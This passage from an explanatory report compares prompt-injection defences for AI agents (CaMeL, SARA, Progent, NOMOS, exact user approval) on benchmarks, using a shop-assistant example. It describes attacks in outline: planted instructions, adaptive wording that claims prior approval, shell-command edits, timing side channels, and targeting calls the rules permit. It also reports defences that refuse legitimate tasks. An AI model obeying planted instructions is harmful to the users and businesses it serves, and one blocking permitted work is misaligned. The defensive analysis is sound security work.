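| Model and benchmark | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, SARA | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
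| GPT-4o mini, AgentDojo | 72% | 41% | 67% | 15.79% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| GPT-4o mini, AgentDyn | 65% | 25% | 56% | 16.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 88% | 72% | 81% | 33.28% | 0.28% | 0.62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 79% | 49% | 67% | 30.91% | 0.21% | 0.63% |

Both systems stopped nearly all of these attacks, and SARA kept more of the agent's usefulness. SARA's worst result was 0.63%, or about 33 successes in 5,202 attempts. The attempts used four standard wordings, none written to defeat SARA.

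A competitor measured the figures for CaMeL using two small models, which may struggle to write CaMeL's programs. Wang and colleagues, who also compete with CaMeL, measured a similar completion rate of 48% with GPT-4o mini on AgentDojo. Competitors' comparisons can still be misleading. In the SARA tests, 13% to 27% of attacks succeeded against AIRGuard, while AIRGuard's developers had measured 4% with a different model and different tasks.

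The developers also removed parts of SARA one at a time. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate rose from 0.06% to 2.49% when SARA could not reject a call because of its arguments, and to 3.37% without the probe and its records. When they removed the evidence from earlier successful calls, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 53% of its tasks under attack instead of 63%, because SARA no longer accepted file names and similar details that the agent had properly looked up.

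SARA offers no guarantee like that of CaMeL's fixed plan, because models write the list of permitted effects, run the probe and judge the support. SARA reviews calls only after the probe finds text that urges an action, so if the probe mistakes a planted sentence for plain information, every later call goes unchecked. SARA also excludes requests to follow whatever a document says, on the grounds that the user has delegated the decision. It roughly doubles an agent's input tokens.

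### Approving a tool or approving a call

When neither rules nor labels can settle a case, the application can ask Ben. His answer protects the shop only if the software applies it to exactly what he saw. Dongol analyses two forms of approval.

Dongol proves that the first design leaks. Suppose Ben reads a draft reply and approves it, and the software records that the assistant may use `send_email` once. Before the draft is sent, the model obeys a planted instruction and uses this permission to send private data. Ben's reply is then not sent, because the permission has been used up.

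In the second form, the permission specifies the recipient and the full text. A planted call can pass only if it would send the exact email Ben approved. Dongol proves this design secure against an attacker who sees the content and order of the messages, as long as the planted instructions use only the sending tool and the model does not keep obeying them forever. The shop's payment right is limited in the same way, to one amount for one order.

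An attacker who can also measure when the email leaves can learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the planted call succeeds and the email leaves one step early. This hardly matters for the shop, since Ben's replies are seldom identical to a secret. It could matter if he regularly approved very short messages, such as a code or "yes".

A shop that doesn't want to ask Ben can withdraw the sending tool before the assistant reads its first ticket. Dongol proves that this works for any plan if each planted instruction causes a single call and the attacker cannot observe timing. If the software withdraws the tool only after the model receives the ticket, a planted call may get through first. Like the split email assistant, this design suits summaries but not replies.

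These proofs cover only agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted text. An agent that chooses each call after reading the last result has no plan to compare with the reference agent's. The proofs also cover only leaks. An approved email that tells a customer something false reveals no secret, so the proofs do not rule it out.

### Reviewers who stop reading

Exact approval still depends on Ben reading what he approves. CaMeL's developers name user fatigue as a problem, and Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", though neither team measured it. Willison mentions Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, even a reviewer who never tired let attacks through when there was no other defence.

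Suppose Ben approves 80 replies a day and one in a thousand contains something planted. On average, he will approve honest replies for about twelve working days before a bad one appears, and by then he has probably stopped reading closely. If labels show that 76 of the 80 contain only data their recipients may read, the software can send those without asking, and Ben reviews only four a day. Provided the bad replies are among the ones he reviews, he should now refuse about one in fifty.

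Ordinary code should generate the question and display the actual recipient and text. If the model describes the call in its own words, a planted instruction can make the description misleading. The software can also show where each value came from. Ben learns more from "This account number is from an email the shop received today" than from the number alone.

He also needs a way to judge the answer. He will notice eighty strangers' names in a reply to Dora, but he won't notice a false account number for the courier. An approval button doesn't make him phone to check.

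It also helps to check for required approvals before the plan runs. CaMeL checks its policies only when it reaches each call, so it may do a long piece of work and then find that the plan never obtained a required approval. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before anything runs. It translates the plan into a diagram of its possible steps, and a model checker, software that examines every path through the diagram, looks for violations. A company can then require an approval before the dangerous call on every path. If one is missing, the privileged model receives the faulty path and tries to repair the plan. The method treats loops cautiously, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. Because the check runs before anyone has answered, it can confirm only that the plan contains a request for approval.

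## Does the protection hold against an attacker who knows the rules, and what does it cost?

Most of the low attack rates for enforced rules come from tests whose attacks existed before the defence did. A developer who tests against a fixed list can adjust the defence until the listed attacks fail, but an attacker who studies the defence will try attacks that are not on the list. The detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in tests of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues therefore warn that confidence in systems such as Progent and CaMeL may be premature. The one exception they mention is a test in which Progent's developers attacked the model that writes its rules, and report attack success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%.

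### What an attacker gains from knowing the rules

An attacker can reword a text until a detector passes it, but the shop's refund function does not use the conversation at all. If *G* is the set of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal and *A* the set that the rules allow, then as long as

*G* ∩ *A* = ∅,

no wording will help, and the thousandth attempt is as hopeless as the first. The attacker has to find a goal that permitted calls can achieve, or enlarge *A* by corrupting the rules or the records they use.

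The banking attacks in the NOMOS tests illustrate how little an attack's wording matters. AgentDojo has nine of these attacks, each with a different goal. Yu and colleagues found that for seven of them, the rules only have to check whether the user named the target of the change, such as the account to be paid. The same check would apply if an attacker made up a new story to justify the same kind of payment.

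Knowing the rules helps an attacker find calls in the overlap of *G* and *A*. If the shop pays refunds below 50 euros without asking Ben, an attacker who knows this can ask for 49. NOMOS left such an overlap by allowing payments to anyone the user had paid before. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, an injected payment went to such a person in 11 of 140 attacked runs. The attacker gained nothing, because the money went to someone else. But an attacker who had once sold the user a bicycle would be a permitted recipient and could try to get paid again.

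An attacker can corrupt the rules mainly where a model writes or extends them during the task, as in Progent. If the software or a careless user approves every extension, the attacker only needs to plant text that gets the model to propose the extension they want.

### An independent test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues attacked Progent at that point. They used the small open model Qwen2.5-7B both as the agent and to write the rules, and let extensions take effect automatically. The tasks were the first eight from each of three parts of AgentDojo, combined with all the attacks for that part. They tested AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one they wrote, which presented the harmful action as a necessary step that already had approval. The table gives averages over three runs, with task completion measured under the standard attack.

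| Part of AgentDojo | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, Progent | Adaptive attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse overall than the standard one. Its planted text had to get the agent to propose the action and the rule-writing model to allow it. The researchers suspect that the milder wording they chose for the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to follow the planted instructions. The 2.6% may therefore be due as much to the weakness of the attack as to the defence.

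The workspace attacks failed even without Progent. In the case the researchers examined, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments, and the agent read the planted text but did only what the user had asked. Progent still halved the share of workspace tasks completed, without measurably improving security. When workspace is excluded, Progent lowers the mean attack success rate from about 39% to 6%, again a sixfold reduction.

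The researchers conclude only that their result is consistent with enforced rules being harder to defeat than detectors. They tested one weak model with one hand-written attack template. They did not try an attack that a program had optimized, like those of Nasr and colleagues, or one restricted to tools the rules already allowed. The second omission matters more for the argument about *G* and *A*, because an attacker who knows the rules would look first at permitted calls. The three runs gave similar figures, but they repeated the same tasks with the agent's randomness set to zero, so the agreement shows that the measurement is stable but provides no evidence about other tasks or models. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building a security product on this kind of enforcement.

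### Agents that write commands

Progent and the refund function both check calls with named arguments, but many programming agents instead type commands into a shell, a text interface for running programs. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested agents of this kind on 40 tasks such as fixing bugs and configuring software. The agents could run one command line per turn, and the researchers planted attacks in the files and program output the agents would read.

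Neither Progent nor CaMeL fits such an agent directly, so the researchers adapted both. Their version of Progent identifies the programs each command starts and the places it can affect, then compares these with a list derived from the user's task. Their CaMeL-style control derives fixed data-flow rules from the user's request but omits CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. For each model and defence, they ran 200 combinations of attack and task.

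| Model | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL-style | Attacks, Progent | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL-style | Tasks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 31.5% | 35.0% | 48.5% | 41.5% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.7% | 31.9% | 30.5% | 23.6% | 25.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.5% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 54.0% | 31.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% | 55.2% | 63.5% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 25.5% |
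| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 9.2% | 27.1% | not recorded | not recorded | not recorded |

Nine of the ten changes in attack success could be due to chance. The exception is an increase from 6.5% to 27.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Progent.

The results are probably poor because a command line has no small set of typed arguments to check. `issue_refund` takes four values, and code can compare most of them with a record or a list. A shell command is a single string that can start almost any program, and when it runs a script, it includes only the file's name, not its contents. The attacks in this comparison included lowering a version number in a project file and switching on a debugging option. A programming agent routinely makes similar edits, so a rule that lets it do its work will probably allow these too. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

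The design of the test may also have contributed. None of the 20 attacks in the comparison tried to steal data, which is what CaMeL's rules about data flow are best at preventing. A language model also produced the attack figures by judging the agent's reasoning and actions in each run. Human annotators doing the same task were told to count a run as compromised even if the agent's attempt failed, so a command that the defence blocked may have counted as a successful attack. The strictest monitor tested by Aljumaily and colleagues blocked harmful calls but hardly changed how often the agent's model proposed them. If the INFUSE judge measured something closer to proposals, it would have missed much of the benefit of blocking. A second INFUSE measure checks for actual changes on the computer, but the results for these two defences do not include it.

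Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the increase for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They attribute the model's low attack rate in their main experiment to a spending limit that cut its runs short. If the limit also affected this comparison, the 6.5% starting point is too low.

They restrict their conclusion to their own adaptations of Progent and CaMeL. On the same benchmark, Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injection, reduced attack success from 29.6% to 7.8%. However, the INFUSE attacks were fixed in advance, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta-SecAlign with an adaptive attack, so this result does not make training the safer choice.

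The researchers also took 456 attacks that had succeeded through the shell and repeated them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which give the model structured tools. Only 22% succeeded again. The structured tools may have contributed to the drop, but attacks selected because they had succeeded once would probably succeed less often on any second attempt, and the products differ in other ways. The shop can avoid the problem by not giving its support assistant a shell.

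### Tasks that change along the way

Structured tools do not help much if the rules cannot anticipate which tools a task will need. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, find that the agent has to revise its plan as it works in only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, a stricter count than that of Costa and colleagues. A defence can therefore score well on AgentDojo by holding the agent to its original plan. All 60 AgentDyn tasks require a change of plan. They take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's, and offer 33 tools instead of 20.

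The content an agent reads also contains instructions that it needs to follow. For instance, a user asks for a purchase, and the shopping site replies that it has emailed a one-time password to confirm the order. The agent then has to open the inbox, which nobody could have predicted from the request. A defence that rejects every outside instruction would stop the agent from completing the purchase. With a detector from Protect AI, GPT-4o completed none of the tasks.

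The table shows task completion without attacks, and attack success with AgentDojo's standard attack template.

| Model | Tasks, no defence | Tasks, CaMeL | Tasks, Progent | Attacks, no defence | Attacks, CaMeL | Attacks, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
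| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it also left the agent unable to do the tasks, because it requires a plan made in advance and none of these tasks can be planned that way. Progent can extend its rules during a task. According to Li and colleagues, however, its rule-writing model had difficulty assigning the right permissions among so many tools, and the mistakes accumulated over long tasks until they blocked nearly every useful tool.

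The loss in completed tasks depends on the test set-up. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reported that CaMeL completed 25% of AgentDyn's tasks with GPT-4o mini, whereas it completed none with the same model in Li and colleagues' own test. Li and colleagues also told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. CaMeL and Progent both ask a person to approve steps that the rules do not cover, so the test measures the loss when nobody is available to approve them.

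AgentDyn provides much less evidence about security because, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, their attacks are weak against the newest models. Attacks they tailored to its scenarios succeeded only 2.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-5 mini, 3.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.6% against GPT-5.1.

### Where the costs come from

The biggest drawback of these defences is usually that they refuse legitimate work. Suppose the shop's assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and handles 10,000 tasks, ten of which contain a planted instruction. At AgentDyn's rates, Progent would leave 5,500 more tasks for Ben to do by hand. Without Progent, the shop could expect 0.3 successful attacks if each had a 3.0% chance of succeeding. Ordinary support tickets are simpler than AgentDyn's tasks, so Ben would have fewer extra tasks than this, and a determined attacker would send more than ten tickets. Still,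 strict rules for every action are hard to justify with a model that already resists most attacks. They make more sense for actions where one successful attack would be very damaging, such as exporting the customer list.

Rules also need maintenance. For the three customer-service domains that Yu and colleagues worked on, a person had to prepare a list of 34 conditions for NOMOS. When they had a leading commercial model compile the airline's policy, one of the resulting rules would have blocked every call to all 14 tools, and only a check at loading time removed it. Two rules that each pass the checks can still block each other if each forbids the tool that would satisfy the other.

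A rule that does nothing may go unnoticed, whereas employees will soon report one that blocks everything. In one set of rules for AgentDojo's Slack tasks, a rule tested an argument that its tool did not have, so it never took effect. Attacks got through in 15 of 105 runs, and the agent completed 57.1% of its ordinary tasks. After the rule was fixed, no attack got through, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its ordinary tasks. The higher completion rate had depended partly on the broken rule. An organization that sees no loss of usefulness after adding a rule should therefore check that the rule can block something.

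A check run by ordinary code adds almost no delay or computation, but one that uses a language model can add a lot of both. In PolicyGuard, a language model reads the whole conversation before each call that would change data. Yu and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that it made conversations 74% longer on average. In the independent test of Progent, the defended agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended one, because a model wrote the initial rules and checked whether to update them after each tool call. If a ticket normally takes four calls of two seconds each, it would then take two minutes instead of eight seconds, assuming the extra calls are equally long. Using a smaller model for the rules would reduce the delay, and writing the rules by hand would avoid the extra calls.

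### Rules for one task or for every task

Progent's rules apply to a single request, while NOMOS's rules stay the same until the company changes its policy. Yu and colleagues ran both on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same open model as agent and rule writer, and the agent completed a different number of tasks under each system.

| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
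|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Progent, rules for each task | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS, fixed rules | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Without attacks, the 8-point difference between the two defences could be due to chance, since there were only 16 tasks. The 15-point difference under attack is more reliable. But Yu and colleagues developed NOMOS themselves, and they could test only the version of Progent in which a model writes the rules.

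The shop can review fixed rules and test them on old conversations before using them, and a planted ticket cannot change them while the assistant works. But because the rules stay the same, an attacker has time to study them and look for a permitted route to the goal. Rules written for a single task are harder to predict, but nobody can test them in advance, and they are only as precise as the request. Progent had this problem with a request to pay a bill "like last month".

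Fixed rules cannot take account of what Ben wants at the moment, which is why they would not stop Dora. A shop can use both kinds and run a call only if it belongs to

*F* ∩ *T*,

where *F* contains the calls that the fixed rules allow and *T* those that the rules for the current task allow. This never permits more than either set of rules alone, but it refuses everything that either would refuse. If the results for the banking tasks carried over unchanged, the agent would complete at most 62.5% of them, and fewer if the two sets of rules blocked different tasks.

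The additional rules are most useful when a request needs much less access than Ben's role allows, such as when he asks for a summary of the day's tickets. If he asks the assistant to answer all the tickets, the shop pays for the extra model calls but gains little security.
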